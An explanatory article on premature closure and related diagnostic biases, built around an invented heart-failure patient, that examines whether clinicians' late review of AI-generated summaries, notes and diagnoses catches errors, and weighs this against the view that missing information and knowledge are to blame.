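# Premature closure in AI-assisted diagnosis and why late human review misses it

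## How a diagnosis is reached and where AI now enters

Premature closure is an error in which a clinician accepts a diagnosis before it has been sufficiently verified and stops considering alternatives. It is one of the most common causes of diagnostic error. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) reports that typical estimates of the error rate in clinical practice are 10 to 15 percent, and that the rate is higher when a disease presents unusually, with doctors misdiagnosing about 4 percent of strokes that show the traditional symptoms and 64 percent of those that do not.

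Until recently, a person made the first diagnosis in a case. Now an AI system may make it, and may also write the first summary of the patient's records or the first list of questions. The usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the output before signing, but this works only if the clinician can still tell when the output is wrong. Researchers disagree about when clinicians can do this, and their disagreement is about the order of steps in a diagnosis.

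### From complaint to sign-off

*Primer 3*, a guide to clinical reasoning from the University of California, San Francisco, describes diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, settle on a working diagnosis and revise it as new findings arrive. In a hospital, many people take part in this loop. An invented patient makes the stages easier to follow.

Ruth Dobbs is 71 and has had heart failure for six years. Her heart pumps weakly, so fluid tends to back up into her lungs and legs. Three weeks ago a surgeon at another hospital operated on her left knee, and she has hardly left her armchair since. A clot formed in her calf, and part of it has now broken off and lodged in an artery of her lung. This is a pulmonary embolism, which can kill. Doctors treat it with blood thinners, but nobody knows yet that she has one.

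The patient's *complaint* is that she woke up short of breath. "It's my heart again," she tells the nurse at *triage*, the desk where staff sort patients by urgency. The nurse measures a fast pulse and low oxygen, and types "short of breath, heart failure" as the reason for the visit.

The emergency doctor reads that line on the way to the patient's cubicle and then takes the *history*. The doctor asks whether the patient has been taking her water tablets (she ran out two days ago), how much salt she eats and how many pillows she sleeps on, but does not ask about operations or look closely at her calves. At this stage a doctor also forms *hypotheses* and writes them down as a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. For sudden breathlessness the list ought to include an embolism, but here it has heart failure at the top and a chest infection some way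 below.

The doctor then orders two *tests*, a chest X-ray and a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a substance that rises when the heart is under strain. Ruth's BNP is high, but it always is, and an embolism also strains the heart, so the result does little to distinguish the two conditions. The X-ray shows her enlarged heart but no fluid in her lungs, which fits poorly with worsening heart failure. The doctor settles on heart failure, made worse by missed tablets, as the *working diagnosis*, the explanation on which treatment can start while it stays open to revision.

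When the shift ends at eight in the evening, the emergency doctor gives the ward team a *handoff*, describing Ruth as a 71-year-old with a flare of heart failure. The ward doctor copies the phrase into the admission note. Ruth is still breathless the next morning. At the *sign-off*, a senior physician reads a nurse's entry, an emergency note and a ward note that all agree, and approves the diagnosis and the plan.

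### Five biases and how they differ

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry did much to shape the vocabulary for what went wrong, publishing a list of about thirty biases in 2003. Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* reprints the list. Several of these biases appear in Ruth's case, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards. The emergency doctor anchored on the nurse's line. A doctor who has anchored may keep looking, but each new finding changes the estimate less than it should. Mithoowani, Toma and colleagues argue in *To Err is Human* that anchoring is especially strong when a doctor has seen abnormal test results before taking a history or examining the patient.

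*Confirmation bias* means looking for, or favouring, evidence that supports the diagnosis one already holds. The questions about salt and pillows showed this bias, and so did the reading of the BNP. Mithoowani and colleagues describe an experiment in which 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students made a preliminary diagnosis and then searched for further information. Thirteen percent of the psychiatrists and 25 percent of the students searched for confirming evidence, and this led to more wrong diagnoses.

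Premature closure means that a doctor stops considering other diagnoses too early. Croskerry's list includes the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." Ruth's doctor did this when he or she accepted heart failure without a test that could have distinguished it from an embolism. A doctor can also close too early without having anchored, for instance by seizing on the last result to arrive.

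*Diagnostic momentum* occurs when a tentative diagnosis comes to be accepted as definite as it passes from person to person and through the record. Croskerry describes the label becoming "stickier and stickier" as patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians pass it on, until every other possibility has been dropped. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Ruth's ward doctor had no particular reason to doubt a colleague, and the senior physician took three entries for three separate opinions when all of them came from one remark at the triage desk.

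Croskerry's list doesn't include a bias specific to machines, but the 2025 UCSF primer includes one called "automation complacency". The broader term is *automation bias*, which means relying too much on automated output, either by accepting its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. Suppose the hospital runs a program that searches each patient's record for signs of embolism risk. Ruth's knee operation is in another hospital's files, so no alert appears, and the doctor treats the missing alert as an all-clear. Automation bias differs from the other four biases because the mistaken trust is in a program. It can contribute to any of them, since a doctor may anchor on a program's output just as readily as on a nurse's report.

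Writers do not always distinguish anchoring from premature closure. The UCSF primer puts them in a single row of its table of biases. The distinction matters because it affects which remedy will help. Another test result may help a doctor who has anchored and is still weighing the evidence, but it will do less for one who has settled on a diagnosis and stopped ordering tests.

### The evidence from before AI

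*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) is the standard source on how often these faults occur. The researchers collected 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists, drawn from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed each case's records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed every contributing factor.

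The researchers judged nobody at fault in seven of the 100 cases. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors played a part in 74 percent of cases and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65 percent. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, though critics of the bias explanation have since disputed this finding.

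The two percentages overlap because system and reasoning factors both contributed in nearly half the cases (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015, *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'*). Ruth's case would be one of these. Her surgical record was at another hospital, which is a system failure, and the reasoning also failed because nobody asked her about operations.

Mull and colleagues describe a real patient whose case resembles hers. An emergency resident handed over a breathless woman with a diagnosis of heart failure, and the diagnosis went unchanged through several changes of staff. On the third day, two junior residents noticed that her chest X-ray might point to a lung disease. The attending physician dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again. A day later, her old medication lists arrived and showed that she had been taking a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan from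 the first day, lost until then in a reading queue, turned out to be normal. She had tuberculosis and died of it. The residents' late check did find the mistake, but it changed nothing until other evidence came in.

In the case Newman-Toker discusses, doctors gave a 44-year-old man with headaches a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, in the brain. He felt better on steroids. Over the following months the word "provisional" dropped out, mostly from the record but also from his clinicians' thinking, while successive scans showed the lesions growing. A second biopsy, four months after his first visit, found an aggressive brain tumour. Steroids relieve the swelling around such tumours, so his improvement had never been good evidence for vasculitis. The pathologist had been unsure from the start, but that doubt never properly reached the doctors treating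 him.

Cases like these are weak evidence because the people who classify the errors already know the outcome, and Croskerry warns in his own list that this knowledge distorts judgements of what a clinician could have seen at the time. The classification is also inconsistent. In *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, Awanzo and Thompson (2025) reviewed 16 articles, including a registry study of emergency patients who needed intensive care within 48 hours of admission to an ordinary ward. They name anchoring as the most prominent bias in that study in one passage, for the year 2019, and premature closure in another. The 74 percent is therefore best read as experts' judgement, in hindsight, of cases that came to light because something had gone wrong. It does not measure how often doctors in general close too early. An experiment has since timed closure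 directly in students.

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) avoided the problem of hindsight by starting from ordinary visits. They studied 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath, all in the US health system for military veterans between 2011 and 2018. In 4.1 percent of the visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit, which was typed before any physician saw the patient. The researchers compared these with the same physician's other visits, adjusting for age, severity of heart failure, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery and other risks.

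| | Triage entry mentions heart failure | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, where they did it | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Physicians ordered a BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism found within 30 days, emergency diagnoses included | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If the nurses had mentioned heart failure only when an embolism really was less likely, fewer embolisms should have turned up later in that group, but Ly and colleagues found no significant difference (bottom row). The two groups seem to have had embolisms about equally often, but physicians looked for them less often and more slowly when the nurse had mentioned heart failure.

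These results should be read with caution because the label was not assigned at random, and a nurse may know things that the database doesn't record. Patients who blame their heart when talking to the nurse probably do the same with the doctor, so the patient's own account, rather than the typed line, may have influenced the doctor. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out. The gap in emergency diagnoses also rests on very few patients, since an unadjusted rate of 0.05 percent in about 4,400 labelled visits amounts to about two. The gap in testing is more reliable because it rests on far more visits. The researchers think anchoring explains only a small part of all delayed diagnoses of embolism. They suggest first giving physicians the patient's signs and symptoms without a diagnosis.

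### Where AI output enters

The triage entry mattered because it existed before the physician had formed a view. Several kinds of AI output are now produced at the same stage or earlier. A case's *AI framing* is the first hypothesis, summary, question list or label that an AI system gives it. Ruth's case could have one before she leaves home.

Suppose she types her symptoms into a chatbot the night before. She mentions her heart failure and the missed tablets, does not think to mention her knee, and gets a plausible answer about heart failure. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and can answer questions, write summaries and propose diagnoses. The health policy organisation KFF found that 32 percent of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). In a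 June poll, KFF (2026) found that 29 percent did so at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years before. Some users say they do so to diagnose themselves (Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

Patients often bring what they learn from AI to the clinic. More than half of those who use AI for health do so before or after seeing a doctor, according to a West Health–Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a KFF finding that about 42 percent of those who took physical health advice from AI never followed up with a professional. The rest did, and could repeat the chatbot's explanation there. The patient's own account, whose influence Ly and colleagues could not separate from that of the nurse's entry, may therefore come partly from AI.

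At the clinic, automated intake software may interview Ruth and send the doctor a summary. The questions it leaves out matter as much as the answers it records, since a list written for heart patients may have no question about surgery. A triage program may then calculate a risk score from her pulse, oxygen level and complaint, and image-reading software may mark suspicious areas on her X-ray before a radiologist opens it.

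Physicians' use of AI has grown quickly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey by the physician network Doximity in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily. Early in 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked 1,692 physicians which uses of AI they had brought into their practice, and 72 percent named at least one (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). The better-known figure of 81 percent from the same survey also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The share using AI to summarize patients' charts rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 28 percent, and the share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 12 to 17 percent. The share using it to document visits, charts or billing codes was also 28 percent.

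The AI output that doctors see is more often a summary or a note than a proposed diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports the same pattern among 950,000 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence, an AI service for medical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, but only 13.9 percent of the 270 million queries concerned diagnosis. Surveys limited to "AI diagnosis" will still miss much of AI's influence, because a chart summary that opens with "known heart failure" frames the case without proposing a diagnosis.

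Whether a clinician has already formed a view when the output appears depends on the type of output and on who is reading it.

| AI output | Stage | Has the clinician who reads it already formed a view? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's chatbot answer | Before the complaint | No |
| Intake interview and its summary | Before the history | No |
| Triage score | Triage | The nurse perhaps, the treating doctor no |
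| Chart summary | Usually before the history | Usually not |
| Marks on an image | Tests | The treating doctor yes; the radiologist not, if the software runs first |
| Differential diagnosis | Whenever the doctor asks | Often, and the wording of the question may reflect it |
| Draft note | After the visit | The doctor who saw the patient yes, the next reader no |

The draft note at the bottom of the table is easy to underrate. The emergency doctor who saw Ruth reads it after assessing her, and corrects it if needed. But the ward doctor may read it before meeting her, so it can come ahead of the doctor's own assessment, as the nurse's line did at triage. If the software also shortens "possible heart failure" to "heart failure", it removes in one step the uncertainty that took months to disappear in the vasculitis case.

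Most checks on AI output come at the end of this sequence. A *late review* is a check made once the checker can see the AI output, usually just before sign-off. Ruth's senior physician, reading on the second morning, would now have an intake summary, a chart summary and a draft note to compare. All three would point to heart failure and omit the knee.

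## The case that later reviewers inherit the first answer

Proponents of this view expect late reviews, like the one by Ruth Dobbs's senior physician, to fail often, even when the reviewer is careful. By then, the AI's first answer has influenced which questions staff asked, which replies they recorded and which tests they ordered, so the reviewer is testing the AI's answer against evidence it helped to select.

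The claim about evidence grows out of older work on anchoring and diagnostic momentum. Recent writing on AI oversight focuses more on the reviewer. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that people are prone to error and their watchfulness is too unreliable to keep AI safe. They wanted to keep human checks, and suggested ways to design systems that make clinicians' vigilance more effective.

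### How the first answer selects the evidence

Suppose the intake program at Ruth's hospital finds "heart failure" in her old records and starts with its questions for heart patients. Ruth answers truthfully, and no question gives her a reason to bring up her knee.

The program then writes a summary that doesn't mention surgery. A reader cannot tell whether the program asked about operations and Ruth said no, or whether it never asked. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the checker has to recognise what is absent. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* makes the same point about changes of emphasis. If Ruth says that one calf is sore and the program writes "leg swelling", the note still reads smoothly, and swollen legs fit heart failure well.

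Doctors choose tests based on what they suspect, so a doctor who has read the summary orders a scan for a clot only if a clot comes to mind. This fits what Ly and colleagues found in the veterans' hospitals.

By the time a physician signs off, the file contains a high BNP, an enlarged heart and a missed prescription. These findings are all true, but they make heart failure look better supported than it is because nobody looked for findings that would count against it. A physician who expects heart failure can explain away the clear lungs on the X-ray, the one result that doesn't fit.

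Later reviewers would inherit a correct first answer in the same way. If the program asked every breathless patient about recent operations, Ruth's knee operation would be in the file and somebody would probably have ordered the scan. The view therefore concerns cases where the AI starts out wrong, and it doesn't establish how common those are.

US health authorities already allow AI to work first and a clinician to review afterwards for annual wellness visits. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, updated its guidance on these visits in November 2026. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that AI may now give the health risk assessment, pull histories from the record, reconcile the medication lists and draft the prevention plan, and that the clinician reviews each of these. A clinician must still conduct the visit, and so has a chance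 to ask the patient something the program did not.

### From decision-maker to reviewer

Biro and Salvador (2025), in *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describe a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. (The brief gives their views and is not an official AHRQ position.) Clinicians used to write a diagnosis or a message from scratch. Now they decide whether to accept, reject or revise one, and become "the final filter". Biro and Salvador doubt that people do this job consistently, and they draw their reasons from older research on automation:

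- *Complacency.* People monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, and so miss the few failures that occur.
- *Functional fixedness.* Once a plausible diagnosis is on the screen, clinicians find it harder to think of less obvious ones.
- *Confirmation bias.* An output that matches what the clinician already suspected gets less scrutiny.
- *Automation bias.* Clinicians lean on the output most when they are busy, and hospitals often introduce AI because clinicians are busy.

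The AHRQ brief also mentions the generation effect: people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor whose notes come from software may remember less about the patient than one who wrote the notes. This weakens human review, since the doctor's memory is one of the few sources of information that did not come from the program.

Reviewers also learn from experience to trust the AI. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to hold the physician responsible when the AI "was right the last 20 times" and then goes wrong. A program that errs in one case out of 50 will get 20 in a row right about two times in three, and one that errs in one case out of 500 will nearly always do so. After 20 correct answers, a doctor can't tell which program she has, but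 she has had 20 experiences of checking and finding nothing wrong.

The reviewer also has little time. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that "rushed" care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) blames schedules that assume the AI is right and productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice. Abulibdeh and colleagues make the strongest claim in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that human oversight of medical AI serves "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection".

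Even a reviewer who spots the error may leave it alone, because overruling the AI can mean extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor goes along with the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify doing no biopsy, and may face a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right.

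The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this advice rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably find and correct the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. They also object that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared the arrangement to a soccer team with "Everybody off the field except the goalie."

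Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* gives van de Sande and colleagues' list of what a reviewer needs for oversight to work: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The two residents who questioned the chest X-ray in the tuberculosis case had noticed the right thing but lacked authority.

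### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A short calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. All the figures in it are illustrative. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer detects and corrects, and *o* the share of correct AI answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

An AI that is wrong about 10 percent of 1,000 patients makes 100 errors. Assume for now that the reviewer never overrules a correct answer (*o* = 0). A reviewer who detects 70 percent of the errors leaves 30, for a final error rate of 3 percent. One who detects 30 percent leaves 70, for a final error rate of 7 percent.

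The natural remedy is a second reviewer. If the two are independent, the second catches the errors that the first missed at the same rate as any others. Out of 100 errors, 9 remain if each reviewer catches 70 percent, and 49 remain if each catches 30 percent.

Reviewers who read the same file are not independent. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors, half of them leave no trace in the file, like the missing question about Ruth's knee, and each reviewer notices 60 percent of the rest. Each reviewer working alone would catch 30 errors. After the first review, 70 remain, including 20 that can be found in the file. The second reviewer catches 12 of those 20, leaving 58. More reviewers reading the same file cannot reduce the total below 50 unless somebody goes back to the patient.

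| Errors left out of 100 | One reviewer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each detects 70%, independently | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Each detects 30%, independently | 70 | 49 | 34 |
| Each detects 30%, but half of the errors leave no trace in the file | 70 | 58 | 53 |
| Each detects 30%, and all detect the same ones | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Real reviewers would seldom reach the extreme in the bottom row, because people notice different things. Full independence is just as unlikely, with or without AI, because a disease that presents unusually is hard for everyone to diagnose.

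An AI's second opinion can also be shaped by the physician's framing. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) cites an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges between physicians and an AI. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen the physician's list, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A physician who took the AI's agreement as a second opinion would often have been seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

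The earlier calculation favored the reviewer by setting *o*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer overrules, to zero. If the reviewer who detects 30 percent of errors also overrules 5 percent of correct answers, that adds 45 new errors to the 70 that remain, for a total of 115, compared with 100 for the AI alone. At that detection rate, review reduces errors only if *o* is below about 3.3 percent. For an AI that errs in 1 percent of cases, the limit drops to about 0.3 percent. A 2026 JAMA article, excerpted by the investment firm Khosla Ventures, argues that humans who step in to correct AI are likely to worsen its results. Wachter now treats this as an open question, so people who distrust late review disagree about what should replace it.

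Measured values of *d* vary widely. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports a study in which junior clinicians caught 15.8 percent of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. At that rate, reviewers would miss 84 of the 100 errors. But *For the record* cites a better result for notes made by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a *d* of nearly 90 percent. A likely reason for the gap is that someone checking a dictated note can compare it with the speaker's own words. Holders of this view would expect reviewers to catch more errors when they have a source of information besides the AI's text.

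### What the view predicts

If later reviewers do inherit the first answer, trials should find several things:

- Clinicians who see a wrong AI answer do worse than clinicians who see no AI answer at all. A comparison with clinicians who see a correct answer is not enough, since correct advice may raise scores without wrong advice lowering them.
- Clinicians who start from a wrong framing ask fewer of the questions, and order fewer of the tests, that could reveal the true disease.
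- A reviewer who takes the history afresh catches more errors than an equally skilled one who reads the AI-assisted file.
- Detection gets worse the longer the AI has been right.

Reviewers may keep a wrong diagnosis mainly because the file lacks the deciding finding, or mainly because they defer to the AI or have stopped looking. If the main problem is the missing finding, adding it to the file should lead them to correct the diagnosis, but otherwise many will keep the wrong diagnosis even with the finding in front of them. To fix the problem, a hospital needs to know which cause is the main one, because better records would help with missing findings but do little about deference.

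### The objection that doctors do overrule AI

Clinicians don't accept everything AI gives them. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI to draft their notes, 44 percent said they find errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation, and 41 percent said they correct nearly all of it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

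Proponents can reply that a count of corrections leaves out every error that nobody noticed, so *d* cannot be calculated from it. The general practitioners had also just seen the patient and could compare the draft with what they remembered. About half of the practitioners called the errors insignificant or minor. Fixing a wrong dose or an odd phrase is a different task from noticing that the whole case, as written, supports the wrong diagnosis.

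An experiment with known errors strengthens the reply. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the next ten, then 50 percent, and finally zero.

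In the last ten recordings the participants were right 58 percent of the time, so they overruled more than half of the AI's wrong answers. The objection is correct to that extent. But from the second stage on, they did worse with the AI than participants did without it on the same sounds. Only 12.5 percent reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting less reliable, though 37.5 percent did when the researchers asked directly. When the AI was right 90 percent of the time, they scored 81 percent, so by the formula above they must also have overruled more than 9 percent of its correct answers.

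Most faults in a hospital are unlike a program that collapses within 40 recordings. In the final stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture, which may have confused people. But the participants could replay each complete recording as often as they liked. The trial therefore tested deference to the AI but not the selection of evidence, and Ruth's senior physician would have to contend with both.

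## The case that wrong information and missing knowledge are to blame

Several researchers in medical education object that the term "premature closure" describes an error without explaining it. Ruth Dobbs's doctor stopped looking because the available information pointed to heart failure. In other cases every fact is in the file, but the doctor doesn't know which facts distinguish one disease from another. If these are the real causes, hospitals should improve doctors' knowledge and the information they receive, and warnings about bias will do little to prevent errors.

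On this view, a doctor who accepts a wrong answer from an AI may be acting sensibly if they know that the AI is usually right and have no evidence that it is wrong this time.

### Naming biases after the event

The belief that faulty reasoning matters more than ignorance owes much to reviews like the one by Graber, Franklin and Gordon, whose reviewers knew that each case had ended in error. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested how much knowing the outcome affects reviewers' judgments. They gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases, and asked which biases each case showed. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

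Zwaan and colleagues recruited the physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were not novices. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement on individual biases between 0.000 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

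The cases were ambiguous, so physicians might agree more about an obvious error. The effect of knowing the outcome is harder to dismiss. If reviewers find twice as many biases once they learn that a diagnosis was wrong, counting biases in misdiagnosed cases cannot establish that bias caused the errors.

Experiments avoid hindsight, but *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 editorial by Rodman and Zwaan, points out that they often use vignettes (written patient cases) designed to lead the reader into a predictable error. Such a vignette can show that a bias is possible, but not how often it occurs with real patients.

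### A misleading finding, early or late

That limit applies to the experiment that timed premature closure directly. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 vignettes to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each vignette had three versions, with a misleading finding at the beginning, at the end or absent. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version.

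The misleading finding was a detail that attracts attention because doctors strongly associate it with another disease. In one vignette, a 45-year-old lawyer who drinks heavily has pain in his upper abdomen, an irregular liver and other signs of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The misleading finding is his operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error related to it.

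The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long the students spent on each. Al Essa and colleagues wanted to use these times to choose between two explanations. Students should spend less time reading the case if an early misleading finding makes them settle on a diagnosis too soon, and more if it makes them weigh two competing diagnoses.

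| | No misleading finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors related to the misleading finding (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.486 | 0.410 | 0.466 |

The students read about 11 percent faster when the misleading finding came at the beginning than when it was absent. The difference was largest for the physical examination, at about 16 percent, which they reached after the misleading finding. One would expect this if they had already made up their minds. When the finding came at the end, their reading time did not differ significantly from when it was absent.

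However, neither accuracy nor the number of related errors differed significantly between the early and late versions. Students who read about the prostate operation at the end had read most of the case at close to normal speed, yet they chose the wrong disease about as often as students who read about it early. The misleading finding clearly did harm, but the experiment doesn't establish that closing early added to it.

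The instructions may also have encouraged haste. Al Essa and colleagues told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, adding that "the first impression is often correct". They acknowledge that this could have amplified the effects. They also acknowledge that faster reading is not unique to premature closure, since students looking only for confirmation might also have skimmed.

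They give premature closure a smaller role in their discussion than in their title. They think it results from the confidence that an early wrong hypothesis inspires, and write, "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." They also think missing knowledge makes people susceptible to such information. Their figures fit this, since the students scored only 0.27 out of 1 even without misleading information.

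### What a perfect reasoner would do

*The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026), a reply published in August, offers an explanation that the researchers had not considered. Only they knew that the misleading finding was a distraction. To students it was one more piece of clinical information, and a history of prostate cancer does make a recurrence more likely. Norman argues that a program calculating the probability of each disease from the evidence in the vignettes would also shift towards the wrong disease when the misleading finding was present. He reports that an AI model of such a calculation did so on the cirrhosis case.

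Norman's program would follow Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in one disease than in the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that heart failure is four times as likely as an embolism in a breathless patient of Ruth's age. A history of heart failure, which Ruth has, is three times as common with a flare of heart failure as with an embolism, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Clear lungs on the X-ray are four times as common with an embolism, which lowers the odds to 3 to 1. A recent knee operation is ten times as common with an embolism, which makes the odds 10 to 3 in favour of the embolism.

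Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, provided that each finding is independent of the others within each disease, so a perfect reasoner would reach the same odds whether "heart failure" came first or last. But a perfect reasoner who didn't know about the knee operation would still stop at 3 to 1 for heart failure and rank the wrong disease first.

The 3 to 1 odds justify the ranking, but they still mean a 25 percent chance of an embolism, which is far too high to leave a deadly disease untested. A doctor can therefore weigh the evidence correctly and still stop investigating too early. Al Essa's students had to name only the most likely disease, so their answers don't show whether they would have stopped there.

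An experiment on the order of evidence fits Norman's argument. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues gave 52 cardiology residents 12 ambiguous cases of chest pain. Some residents saw the electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before the history, and others saw it after. Once they had seen both, the first group's diagnostic accuracy was 0.74 and the second's was 0.75. Residents who already knew the history spent 40 seconds on the EKG, compared with 64 seconds for the others, and were about as accurate, so a shorter reading time is not in itself a sign of error.

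But doctors do not always behave like Norman's program. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave 55 residents vignettes containing information that should not have raised their estimates. Some included typical but uninformative features, such as obesity in a patient who might have Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disease. So many people are obese that obesity does little to identify who has the syndrome. Such features raised the residents' estimated odds of the disease by a factor of 2.83.

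Phang and colleagues also asked some residents whether they agreed with an absurdly high figure for how common a disease was, and asked others about an absurdly low one. Residents given the high figure estimated odds about twice as great as those given the low one. They had only 90 seconds per vignette, and some may have taken the figure for a hint. Even so, a perfect reasoner would not have raised its estimate because of obesity, so at least some of the doctors' apparent bias is probably real.

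### Knowledge as protection

The dispute about knowledge goes back to Graber's 100 cases. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, note that the reviewers attributed only around 3 percent of those errors to gaps in knowledge. But knowledge affects reasoning, so reviewers can hardly separate the two afterwards. A doctor who never learned that a disease can present in a certain way will seem, in hindsight, to have ignored evidence of the disease.

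Mamede and colleagues therefore measured knowledge directly. They studied availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, in 62 residents. The residents first judged cases that included two particular diseases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled those two diseases but had other causes. In a final test, they saw one finding at a time on a screen and had two seconds to decide whether it belonged to a given disease. The researchers scored only the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases.

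On the four cases where bias was likely, residents in the lower half of the knowledge test gave the misleading diagnosis 0.97 times on average, and those in the upper half gave it 0.35 times. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other four cases. Both groups had practiced for a similar number of years, so experience probably doesn't explain the difference.

In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for anchoring. They tested the knowledge of 68 residents and, a week later, gave them six cases, three of which had a misleading finding early on. Residents who knew more were misled less often than those who knew less, although the two groups did equally well on cases without such a finding.

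In both experiments the residents spent more time on the cases designed to mislead them, while Al Essa's students had spent less. The residents apparently sensed a problem and tried to resolve it, and those who knew the distinguishing findings succeeded more often. The students may therefore have read faster because they were inexperienced or had been advised to trust first impressions, and their speed may be weak evidence of how qualified doctors go wrong.

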